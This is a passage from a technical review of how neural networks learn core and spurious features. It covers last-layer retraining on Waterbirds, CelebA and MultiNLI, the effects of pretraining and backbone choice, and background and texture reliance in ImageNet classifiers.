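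All of these networks started from pretrained weights. On Waterbirds, the ImageNet network that had never trained on the dataset reached 88.7%, though with about 500 reweighting images instead of 224. The 89.9% in the table is therefore weak evidence that a network learns about birds from photographs in which the background always predicts the label. It is better evidence that such training does not destroy bird features the network already has.

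### What remains of the disagreement

The results of Shah and colleagues (2020) are compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who acknowledge this. On Dominoes at 100% correlation, both groups found classifiers that use only the easy half of the image. Shah and colleagues did not test whether a new last layer could find the other half. They also trained on no Dominoes images that broke the correlation, which matters because results at 99% correlation are very different from those at 100%.

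The conflict with Hermann and Lampinen is harder to dismiss because they too fitted linear classifiers to frozen layers. Part of the conflict comes from different baselines. They call a feature suppressed when it is less decodable than in an untrained network, while Kirichenko and colleagues compare its decodability with the best achievable accuracy. A feature can become less decodable during training and still support a useful classifier. The transfer control also reduces the conflict. When the easy half of a Dominoes image always predicted the label, training on the whole image left clothes and vehicles about as decodable as training on the easy half alone, which agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network given two perfect predictors mainly learns one.

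Their XOR result does not fit this explanation, because the easy feature suppressed a harder one without perfectly predicting the label. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that one can construct such cases but argue that many practical datasets are not like them. That is an empirical claim about the datasets people care about, and it does not explain what makes an easy feature suppress a harder one. In the XOR data, the harder feature was wrong 10% of the time and the network had few examples to learn it from, whereas in Dominoes the bottom half was always right and training was long. Later theory suggests that both differences matter.

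### Noise in the core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, show that ERM can favour the spurious feature simply because it is the less noisy of the two. They study a network with two linear layers that predicts a number y. The input has a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂:

y = x₁β + core noise

x₂ = yγ + spurious noise in training, and x₂ = spurious noise alone at test time

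Here β and γ are fixed vectors of length 1. Let c² be the variance of the core noise and s² the variance of the spurious noise in each coordinate. The core noise limits how well anyone can predict y from x₁, and the lowest possible test loss is c²/2. During training, x₂ also carries information about y, and the predictor with the lowest loss uses both parts. It gives the core part a weight of

α = s² / (c² + s²)

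and the spurious part a weight of 1 − α. Even with a strong spurious correlation, ERM therefore has a reason to learn the core feature, because combining two noisy clues is better than using one. But a noisier core feature gets a smaller weight.

A representation with a single entry shows why a new last layer may not repair this. Suppose the entry is the best training mixture. On test data, its core part supplies only a fraction α of the label, and its spurious part is pure noise. The new last layer can multiply the entry by 1/α to recover the full label, but this also multiplies the noise. The spurious part then has weight (1 − α)/α = c²/s², the ratio of core to spurious noise variance. With this rescaling, the test loss is 1 + c²/s² times the lowest possible, which is 25% above the minimum if the spurious noise has four times the variance of the core noise, and five times the minimum if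 the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise.

Ye and colleagues prove two results for wider representations. When 0 < c < s, the test loss after refitting the last layer is at most 1 + c²/s² times the minimum, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t with training time t. When c > s > 0, the loss at the end of training is at least

1 + (c² / 2s²) · q

times the minimum, where q is at most 1 and depends on the spread of the core feature and on the learned weights. With c² = 4s² and q = 1, the loss is at least three times the minimum however long one trains.

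Both results assume unlimited data, squared error, infinitely small training steps, a core signal with more variance than the noise, and a representation wide enough to hold that signal. The upper limit also requires that the network's combined weights never shrink to zero during training, and the lower limit requires that the learned weights on the core part have full column rank. Real networks are not linear, and the theorems do not cover features that differ in difficulty. If both noises are zero, as in the Dominoes images at 100% correlation, α is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Every mixture of the two features then fits the training data perfectly, so the loss does not favour the core feature.

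The researchers tested the prediction on real images by flipping labels to add noise. In their version of Dominoes, CIFAR-10 photographs carry the core feature and MNIST digits carry the spurious one, each with a noise level between 0% and 20%. They compared the decoded accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 before and after ERM training. Training raised decoded accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one. At the other extreme, where the core feature was noisier, training lowered decoded accuracy by 12 points.

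On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues count the core noise as 0% and the spurious noise as 5%, the share of birds on the wrong background. The standard benchmark is therefore a favourable case, because its core feature is less noisy than its spurious one. ERM training improved the worst-group result by 1.8 points with no label noise and reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% label noise. Training was already harmful at 6% label noise, just above the spurious noise. CelebA matched the theory less closely. The researchers discarded some data to lower its spurious noise from 42% to 6%, and the benefit of training shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 as label noise rose to 10%, but never became negative.

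The reweighting labels were noisy too, which could in principle explain the drop. A comparison on Waterbirds argues against that. Features taken from the pretrained network without any use of the labels gave 93.2% with clean labels and 93.1% with 10% noise. Features from ERM training fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. Both sets of features had last layers fitted to equally noisy data, so most of the damage must have occurred while ERM was training the extractor. (These scores use two groups defined by the background alone, and one should not compare them with the usual four-group figures.)

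Freeze then Train keeps some pretrained features fixed and trains the others with ERM. With a quarter of the features fixed, it reached 92.4% on Waterbirds at 10% label noise, nearly 5 points more than ERM. With clean labels, it scored half a point lower than ERM. The combined network is about twice the size of the original.

### Complexity and training time

In the linear model all features are equally easy to compute, but *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varies their difficulty. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of bits determines the core feature, which always equals the label, and a separate set determines the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a share λ of the training examples. In the simplest version each feature is a parity, the product of its bits. A parity of ten bits is much harder for a network to learn than a parity of four.

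The researchers trained a two-layer network on a steady supply of new examples and counted how long it took to learn the core feature. The network took longer when the spurious feature was simpler or its correlation with the label was stronger. The effect of the correlation was small up to a threshold and then rose steeply. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. On training sets of limited size, slower learning led to worse final performance.

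Part of the explanation is that the spurious feature gets a larger gradient at the start of training, so the network learns it first. For a two-layer ReLU network with n-bit inputs, where the spurious feature is a parity of a bits and the core feature is a parity of b bits, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply that the initial gradient is larger on the spurious bits than on the core bits by a factor of roughly (2λ − 1) · n^((b − a)/2). For parities of four and ten bits, this factor grows with the cube of the input length.

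What happens next depends on λ. Once part of the network predicts the label from the spurious feature as well as possible, it gives a probability of λ to the label that this feature indicates. Under the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability of a wrong answer. That probability is 1 − λ for examples that follow the correlation and λ for those that break it. Multiplying by the share of each kind gives a total pull towards the core feature of

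λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a correlation the pull would be ½. The spurious feature multiplies it by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.19 at 95% correlation, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. At 99% the network still gets a signal to learn the core feature, but needs many more steps to use it. At 100% the signal disappears as the fit to the spurious feature becomes perfect. This matches the pattern in Dominoes, where 500 passes were enough at 99% but the vehicles remained poorly decodable at 100%. It may also help explain the drop on ColorMNIST above 95%, since those networks had only five passes.

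The calculation assumes that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature and that the rest still gives an output near zero. Qiu and colleagues do not prove that training produces or maintains this division, and their theory covers only separate phases of learning parities. In their experiments, however, some hidden units put most of their weight on the spurious bits, others come to focus on the core bits, and the two sets stay largely separate. On image data, they found little overlap between the units that matter most for decoding each feature. The mixed core-and-spurious entries in *Deep Attention Reweighting* suggest that the division may not be as clean in larger image networks.

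A network can learn the core feature and still retain the spurious one. At λ around 0.6, the spurious feature became less decodable as the network learned the core feature, but at high λ it remained decodable even after long training, with or without regularisation.

### Features that ERM learns too weakly

ERM can learn a core feature too weakly for it to be of much use. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse a small convolutional network whose inputs contain one core direction and one spurious direction. The training data come from two environments. The core direction disagrees with the label with the same probability in both, while the probability for the spurious direction differs between them. All three probabilities are below one half, and on average the spurious direction disagrees with the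 label less often. They prove that, given enough data, a linear activation function and suitably chosen initial weights and noise, with high probability ERM learns both directions and the spurious one grows faster at every training step.

Chen and colleagues take this as an explanation of why last-layer retraining works. The work of Ye and colleagues suggests more caution, because their linear network falls short after refitting when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. The two results are consistent, since a direction can grow throughout training and still make up too small a share of the representation. Chen and colleagues also warn that the spurious direction can dominate when training time is limited or the core feature is hard for the architecture to learn.

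A weakly learned feature is a particular problem for methods that continue from an ERM network without balanced data. IRMv1, for example, adds a penalty meant to favour features that have the same relation to the label in every environment. Again assuming a linear activation, if ERM has learned the spurious direction well and the core direction hardly at all, the next IRMv1 step weakens the core direction further. In a two-class coloured-digit task where the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 80% or 90%, IRMv1 reached 59.8% on frozen ERM features. It reached 70.6% on features from FeAT, the researchers' own method, which repeatedly trains on examples that the current network gets wrong while preserving what it has already learned.

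The advantage is much smaller when one fits a new last layer with DFR. On five datasets from WILDS, FeAT features gave between 0 and 1.6 points more than ERM features. CivilComments showed no difference, at 77.3% for both. The largest gap was on the satellite images of FMoW, with 43.5% for FeAT and 42.0% for ERM. The reported uncertainties there, 1.3 and 1.9 points, are too large to establish that ERM missed any useful features, though Chen and colleagues cite FMoW as a case where it did.

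## What ImageNet pretraining contributes to the score

Most of the image networks described so far started from ImageNet weights, so their decoded accuracy reflects what they learned from both ImageNet and the benchmark's training set. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two contributions by leaving out one training stage at a time.

### The ablation

The experiment compared three ways of preparing a ResNet-50: pretraining on ImageNet followed by training on the benchmark (fine-tuning), pretraining alone, and training on the benchmark from random weights. The table gives each network's worst-group accuracy after DFR.

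| What the extractor trained on | Waterbirds, original classifier | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, original classifier | CelebA, new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | none | 88.7% | none | 73.1% |
| The benchmark only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining raises decoded accuracy far more than fine-tuning does. Pretraining adds 39 points to a network that trains on the benchmark, while fine-tuning adds 4 points to an ImageNet network. On CelebA, fine-tuning has the larger effect, adding 15 points compared with 3 for pretraining. The CelebA figures have standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, so the 3-point gain is uncertain, but the 12-point gap between ImageNet training alone and CelebA training alone is too large to be noise.

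A decoded accuracy of 53.9% on Waterbirds is little better than flipping a coin, which would be right about half the time in every group. The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points, from 6.9%, but much of that rise could occur even if the representation contained nothing about birds. A layer that stops using the background and has no other information will do about as well as guessing.

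CelebA gives better evidence about what ERM can learn by itself. Without any pretraining, a new last layer raised the network's score from 39.8% to 85.0%. The network's representation contained a lot of information about hair colour that the original last layer had used badly, and none of it came from ImageNet.

A complete two-by-two design would also include a network with random weights and no training. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test one, which matters most for CelebA. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from a layer of an untrained AlexNet, and blond hair is identified largely by colour. An untrained network would probably do much worse on CelebA than on Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic images, because hair covers only part of a photograph and its appearance changes with the lighting. Still, without that measurement we can't tell how much of the 85.0% comes from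 training.

### Why the order reverses

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the Waterbirds result by the size of the training set, which at 4,795 images is too small to train a good feature extractor from random weights. CelebA has 162,770 training images, 34 times as many.

The two datasets also differ in how much a network gains from learning the core feature. The background alone predicts 95% of the training labels on Waterbirds, whereas a network cannot fit the CelebA training set without learning something about hair. The network trained on Waterbirds from random weights had a weighted mean accuracy of 88.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, similar to the 95% and 0% that a rule using only the background would get. The ablation doesn't include a run from random weights on the same number of images with balanced backgrounds, which would show how much of the failure comes from the correlation.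 The Dominoes experiments, which also trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, suggest that a 95% correlation isn't enough to cause the failure.

Pretraining can be necessary even when the training set is large. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs, more than CelebA has photographs. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT on it from random weights, decoded accuracy reached only 45.4%, where guessing among three classes would give 33%. BERT's pretrained weights gave 37.4% without any training on MultiNLI, and pretraining followed by training gave 73.8%. To decide whether one sentence follows from another, a network needs a broad knowledge of English, which BERT can get from books and Wikipedia but not from MultiNLI's sentence pairs. Recognising blond hair requires much less knowledge. Whether a dataset is large enough to make pretraining unnecessary therefore depends on how difficult its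 core feature is to learn.

The BERT model without pretraining learned the spurious feature of MultiNLI, which is the presence of negation words. A last layer fitted on its representation to detect these words reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 83.6% for the pretrained and fine-tuned model.

ImageNet's classes explain the rest of the reversal. The 1,000 standard classes include dozens of kinds of bird, such as pelicans, albatrosses, jays and goldfinches. A network that can tell these apart has most of what Waterbirds requires, and the new last layer only has to sort the bird features into two classes. No ImageNet class depends on whether a person is blond, so ImageNet training does not reward a network for representing hair colour. The frozen ImageNet network did poorly on CelebA overall as well as in its worst group, with a weighted mean accuracy of 80.9%, compared with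 89.6% for the fine-tuned network in the same ablation.

The frozen ImageNet features fit CelebA badly, scoring 73.1%. Training a whole network on the balanced validation data alone gave better results, 84.4% starting from ImageNet weights and 77.8% starting from random ones, although the validation set has only 182 blond men. On Waterbirds, the frozen features nearly matched the network that started from ImageNet weights and did far better than the one that started from random weights.

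The overlap is even greater with ImageNet-22k, a larger version of the dataset with about 22,000 classes. Izmailov and colleagues point out that its classes include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. Pretraining on ImageNet-22k therefore amounts to training on a more detailed version of the benchmark's task.

Duplicate photographs would be a more direct form of overlap. The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, and any CUB photograph that is also in ImageNet may show a test bird that the network saw in pretraining. Both research groups used standard pretrained weights, with the bird classes and any duplicates left in the pretraining data. Their scores therefore don't show how much of the performance comes from a general ability to recognise birds and how much from memory of particular photographs. Pretraining a network on ImageNet without the bird images, then repeating the ablation, would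 show how much the Waterbirds score depends on those images.

### Many networks, before and after training

Izmailov and colleagues kept the DFR procedure fixed and varied the network. They trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images of FMOW and a set of chest X-rays. The models ranged from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. Every model on a given dataset used the same default training settings. The researchers say these settings suited some vision transformers badly, so those models might have scored higher with other settings.

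They also scored each network's starting weights with a newly fitted last layer. The difference between that score and the score after training shows what the benchmark's training set added.

| Network | Pretraining data | Benchmark | Before training on the benchmark | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Waterbirds | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | Waterbirds | 94.0% | 94.3% |
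| BERT-Base | text | MultiNLI | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | text | MultiNLI | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | text | MultiNLI | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | text | MultiNLI | 61.8% | 84.8% |

(ImageNet-1k is the standard version with 1,000 classes, and DeBERTa is a later language model built on the same lines as BERT.)

Training on Waterbirds improved decoded accuracy little or not at all for most networks. ResNet-50 gained 3 to 5 points, depending on whether one uses the 92.9% in the table or the 91.1% average from the same researchers' comparison of training methods. ConvNeXt Large gained 0.3 points. It had scored 94.0% without training on any images from the Waterbirds training set, higher than the 91% of a ResNet-50 trained with group DRO.

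A network that has never trained on Waterbirds has not been exposed to the dataset's correlation between birds and backgrounds, so its score can't show whether ERM learns a core feature when an easier feature predicts the label. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

On the other three image datasets, training on the benchmark improved every network, but the improvement is not always large. A frozen ConvNeXt XLarge with ImageNet-22k pretraining reached 88.3% on CelebA, 3.9 points below the best result for any trained extractor (92.2%). Kirichenko and colleagues got the same 88.3% from a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Hair colour is much easier to decode from some frozen networks than from the ResNet-50 that scored 73.1%. ConvNeXt XLarge is larger, has a different design and was pretrained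 on more data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these raised the score.

### Comparing backbones

On Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, backbones (the pretrained networks under the last layer) with higher mean accuracy after training on the benchmark also had higher decoded accuracy, and the relation was nearly linear. The original classifiers' worst-group accuracy followed mean accuracy less closely. Many Waterbirds models scored about 20% in their worst group regardless of their mean accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy of the original classifiers, 51%, with a mean of 95.45%. ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher mean, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy.

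This trend helps when choosing between very different backbones, but not between similar ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50s on Waterbirds with different settings. Four of them had a mean accuracy of 98.0% or 98.1%, but their decoded accuracy ranged from 89.5% to 93.1%.

The chest X-rays did not follow the trend. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the misleading feature is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The data contain no healthy patients with a drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not build a balanced reweighting set. They fitted the last layer on all the validation images instead, and the new layer often made little difference.

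The highest scores came from ConvNeXt models. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k reached a decoded accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The ConvNeXt Large in the table above, which reached 94.3% on Waterbirds, was pretrained on ImageNet-22k only. If the ImageNet-1k stage is the only difference between the two, it added 2.9 points on Waterbirds, about ten times as much as training on Waterbirds did, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

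An earlier study reported a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds for a vision transformer with its original last layer, and suggested that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. But ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network, reached 88.9%, also with its original last layer. Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between the two families across all their models. The transformer's advantage over older convolutional networks probably came from its pretraining on ImageNet-22k.

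The choice of backbone matters even more on MultiNLI. Decoded accuracy rose from 73.8% with BERT-Base to 84.8% with DeBERTa-Large. DeBERTa-Base with its original last layer reached 80.4% on the worst group, higher than the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained by training BERT with group DRO, a method designed to improve worst-group accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues compared pretraining methods by training a ResNet-50 on each benchmark from five different sets of starting weights. One set was random, one came from supervised training on ImageNet-1k, and three came from the self-supervised methods DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which need no labels and train a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. Supervised pretraining gave the best decoded accuracy, with the self-supervised methods close behind. Random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds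 or FMOW and were somewhat behind on CelebA.

The ImageNet labels are therefore not essential. A network can learn useful bird features from ImageNet photographs without labels that name the birds. But the networks in this comparison were also trained on the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show how well a new last layer would work on self-supervised features alone.

The exact pretraining data made little difference in one text experiment. A BERT model pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages reached 72% on MultiNLI, less than 2 points below the version pretrained on English text only.

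### Training methods and regularisation

The training method has a much smaller effect than the backbone. Group DRO's advantage over ERM disappeared or shrank to less than 2 points after refitting on the other datasets with group labels, as it had on Waterbirds. Group DRO used early stopping in all of these runs.

| | ERM | ERM, new last layer | Group DRO | Group DRO, new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
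| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

CivilComments has four groups here, not 16. The chest X-rays have no group labels in the training set, so group DRO can't be used on them. Giving more weight to the rarer class raised the original classifier's worst-group AUC from 68.8% to 71.3%, but after refitting, the results with and without this weighting were only 0.9 points apart.

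On CivilComments, refitting the last layer with DFR lowered group DRO's accuracy from 80.4% to 77.3%. The original last layer was also a linear classifier on the same representation, so DFR missed a better solution. Decoded accuracy can therefore underestimate by about 3 points what a linear layer can extract. Differences of 1 or 2 points between training methods are too small to rank their representations, but the 11-point difference between BERT-Base and DeBERTa-Large is harder to attribute to the fitting procedure.

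Moderate regularisation also had small effects. Among the image datasets, weight decay seemed to improve the learned representation only on FMOW. On MultiNLI, decoded accuracy was 73.8% without weight decay and 74.6% at the best weight decay strength. It fell to 66.0% at three times that strength and to 39.9% at ten times.

Data augmentation helped or hurt depending on the images. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, gave the best decoded accuracy on all four image datasets, but training without augmentation was competitive on all except the X-rays. MixUp, which blends pairs of different images, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but reduced the score on FMOW's satellite images from 42% to 30%. The researchers suggest that satellite images contain so much fine detail that the blended versions were too hard to learn from.

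When a network started with pretrained weights, its decoded accuracy came close to its final level within five passes through the training data and then stayed there.

### What the score ranks

If two frozen networks differ in their pretraining, the difference in their Waterbirds scores mainly reflects how well that pretraining prepared each one to recognise birds. The same frozen ResNet-50 scores 88.7% on birds and 73.1% on hair colour, mostly because the features it learned on ImageNet are better suited to recognising birds than hair colour. The gap does not mean that the network resists backgrounds better than it resists gender, since it had not trained on either benchmark's correlation.

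ImageNet pretraining can help even when a benchmark shares no classes with ImageNet. It clearly helped on FMOW, whose satellite images look very different from ImageNet photographs. The choice of pretrained backbone also mattered there. ConvNeXt Small with ImageNet-22k pretraining reached a decoded accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 41.6% for ResNet-50. Pretraining must also supply general features, such as edges, shapes and textures, that are useful for many kinds of image. On Waterbirds, the effect of these features cannot be separated from that of specific knowledge of birds, so a high score there is a poor guide to how a backbone will do on unfamiliar images.

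To measure what a training method adds, researchers should therefore keep the pretrained network fixed and report its decoded accuracy before and after training. By that measure, ConvNeXt Large's 94.3% on Waterbirds is a gain of 0.3 points, while BERT-Base's 73.8% on MultiNLI is a gain of 36 points.

Recent work has tested newer backbones but has not always kept them frozen. In 2026, Holstege and colleagues extended their study of whitening to a DINO-pretrained vision transformer on Waterbirds and CelebA, and to DeBERTa-v3-base on MultiNLI. DeBERTa had a much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT, which agrees with the 2022 results. But Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned both newer backbones on the benchmarks and fitted the last layer to training data without balancing the groups, so their scores are not decoded accuracies and don't show how much of the core feature DINO had learned before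 fine-tuning.

Izmailov and colleagues fit last layers to frozen vision transformers with self-supervised pretraining, including DINO, but none of the models they listed in 2022 was trained on images paired with captions. Overlap with the benchmarks could be even harder to rule out for such image-text networks. CUB dates from 2011 and CelebA from 2015, so pretraining data collected from the web since then may contain the test photographs themselves.

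## Reducing background and texture reliance in ImageNet classifiers

The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments used features from networks trained on ImageNet, which has misleading correlations of its own. Most of its butterfly photographs, for example, also show flowers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a new last layer could make an ImageNet classifier rely less on backgrounds and textures. ImageNet has no group labels for either, so they reported ordinary accuracy on altered images instead of worst-group accuracy.

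### Nine classes with interchangeable backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built the ImageNet-9 dataset to separate the effect of an object from the effect of its background. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. The researchers cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm, then recombined objects and backgrounds.

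| Version | Object | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Foreground only | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a random image of a random class |
| Background only | covered with tiles of background | unchanged |

A network can do badly on Mixed-Rand because the background misleads it or because the pasted object looks odd. Mixed-Same images have the same pasting flaws but a background that suits the object, so Xiao and colleagues measured background reliance as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. This gap was 6 to 14 points for the five ImageNet-trained networks they tested. Their ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. It therefore lost 13.9 points even when the new background suited the object, and another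 6.0 when the background was random.

Networks trained only on photographs from the nine classes had larger gaps, of 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images caused the difference, but a preliminary test supported neither explanation.

Backgrounds also carry information about the object's class. Networks trained on images without the object classified 40% to 50% of the original test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Ignoring backgrounds should therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs, as on Waterbirds.

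*Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs images from the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand test sets that show the same object in the same position, so only the background differs.

### A last layer fitted on random backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted a nine-class last layer on the 45,000 original training images. This baseline scored 92% on foreground-only images and 86% on Mixed-Rand, which shows the same objects against unrelated backgrounds. As on Waterbirds, the classifier therefore got some objects wrong even though the extractor had learned features of them.

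The baseline uses a layer fitted to the nine classes, so it differs from the original ImageNet classifier. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) scores the original classifier without retraining, by adding up the probabilities it gives to the ImageNet classes within each broad class. The ResNet-50 of Xiao and colleagues scored about 10 points lower on Mixed-Rand than the baseline. The two networks have slightly different weights, but fitting a layer to only nine classes probably also raised the baseline's score. The 86% therefore understates how often an unsuitable background misleads the original classifier.

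The researchers then fitted the last layer on Mixed-Rand training images, alone or with an equal number of original images. In Mixed-Rand, each class appears about equally often with each kind of background, so it serves the same purpose as the group-balanced data in DFR. With so many images, they did not need the l1 penalty and used an l2 penalty of fixed strength instead.

Accuracy rose clearly on Mixed-Rand, on foreground-only images and on a new test set of objects pasted onto paintings. The layer fitted on both kinds of image was slightly less accurate on the original photographs, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to the background's real predictive value. When Xiao and colleagues trained a whole network on Mixed-Rand, its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand but fell on the originals.

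Two further checks measured background reliance more directly. The first replaced each test image's background with a random ImageNet-9 background, a painting or one of five plain colours. The baseline's prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases, compared with 92.4% for the layer fitted on Mixed-Rand alone and 93.1% for the layer fitted on both kinds of image.

The second check counted how often the prediction on a Mixed-Rand image matched the class of the background. The figures were 14.8% for the baseline, 11.2% for Mixed-Rand alone and 11.7% for the combination. Kirichenko and colleagues describe these as cases where the prediction matched the background and not the object. But the baseline misclassified only about 14% of Mixed-Rand images, so the count probably includes images whose random background came from the object's own class. If so, a classifier that ignored backgrounds would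 match the background class on one in nine images, or 11.1%, and both retrained layers are very close to that.

Every test set with a clear improvement contains objects cut out of their original photographs, and the experiment did not include Mixed-Same, so some of the accuracy gain may come from the last layer adapting to pasted objects. The drop in background-class predictions is better evidence that the layer also relied less on backgrounds.

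Retraining helped little on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, which are hard to recognise mostly for reasons unrelated to their backgrounds. On the images from the nine classes, it gave a small improvement, and only when it used all 45,000 images. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, behaved much like the ResNet-50 on the background tests but did not improve on ImageNet-R.

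Reducing a classifier's reliance on one misleading feature can increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues documented this "Whac-a-Mole" effect in 2023. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any collection of edited images covers only some of the misleading features in real data. Random backgrounds, for example, leave the object's texture unchanged.

### Images in which shape and texture disagree

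In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by surface pattern. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. This cue-conflict test has 1,280 images in 16 categories, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. They used only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly.

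Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias measure excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, such as "clock" for a cat with elephant skin. Human participants had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

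To train networks that rely less on texture, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The images keep their labels and most of their shapes, but their textures no longer predict the label. The researchers checked this with a network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top-five accuracy was 70% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

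### Retraining on stylised images

Kirichenko and colleagues froze the standard ResNet-50 and fitted a new last layer for all 1,000 classes, using either the stylised images alone or the stylised and ordinary images together. They compared these classifiers with networks trained entirely on the same images. The last column shows results on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. These results are averages over 19 corruptions at five strengths.

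| Part trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Whole network | stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Whole network (Shape-ResNet-50) | both, then ordinary | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| Last layer only | stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
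| Last layer only | both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

Fitting the last layer on stylised images raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60-point gap between the standard network and the one trained on stylised images throughout. Accuracy fell by 11 points on ImageNet and 3 on ImageNet-C, and rose by less than 1 on ImageNet-R. In a figure caption, Kirichenko and colleagues say this layer improves robustness to ImageNet-C corruptions, but their own average fell.

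Training the last layer on both kinds of image worked better. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points, almost as much as the 3.8 points from training the whole network on the same data, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points. On ImageNet-C, training the last layer gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the whole network. Even the best network in the table misclassifies 72% of ImageNet-R, so neither approach helps much with renditions.

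For the vision transformer, fitting the last layer on both kinds of image raised shape bias from 36% to 39.9% and accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.7% to 52.0%, but left accuracy on ImageNet-R at 29%. The results cover only two networks and are opposite, so it is hard to predict which test a new last layer will help with.

Kirichenko and colleagues describe the fully trained comparison networks as trained from scratch, but Geirhos and colleagues report in their appendix that they started these networks from ImageNet weights because this gave better results. The network with a shape bias of 81.4% therefore also began with ordinary ImageNet features, and training on stylised images could change its feature extractor as well as its last layer.

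A new last layer might achieve more than 34.0%. The researchers used no regularisation in the fit and tuned only the batch size, which they chose for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found in 2020 that shape is partly decodable from the features of ImageNet networks on the cue-conflict images, so a layer fitted specifically to predict shape might do better.

### The case of Shape-ResNet-50

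Geirhos and colleagues trained Shape-ResNet-50 on ordinary and stylised images together, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. Its shape bias of 20.5% is slightly lower than the standard network's, but it is more accurate on all three test sets. An object detector built on it scores 75.1 on Pascal VOC, compared with 70.7 for one built on the standard network.

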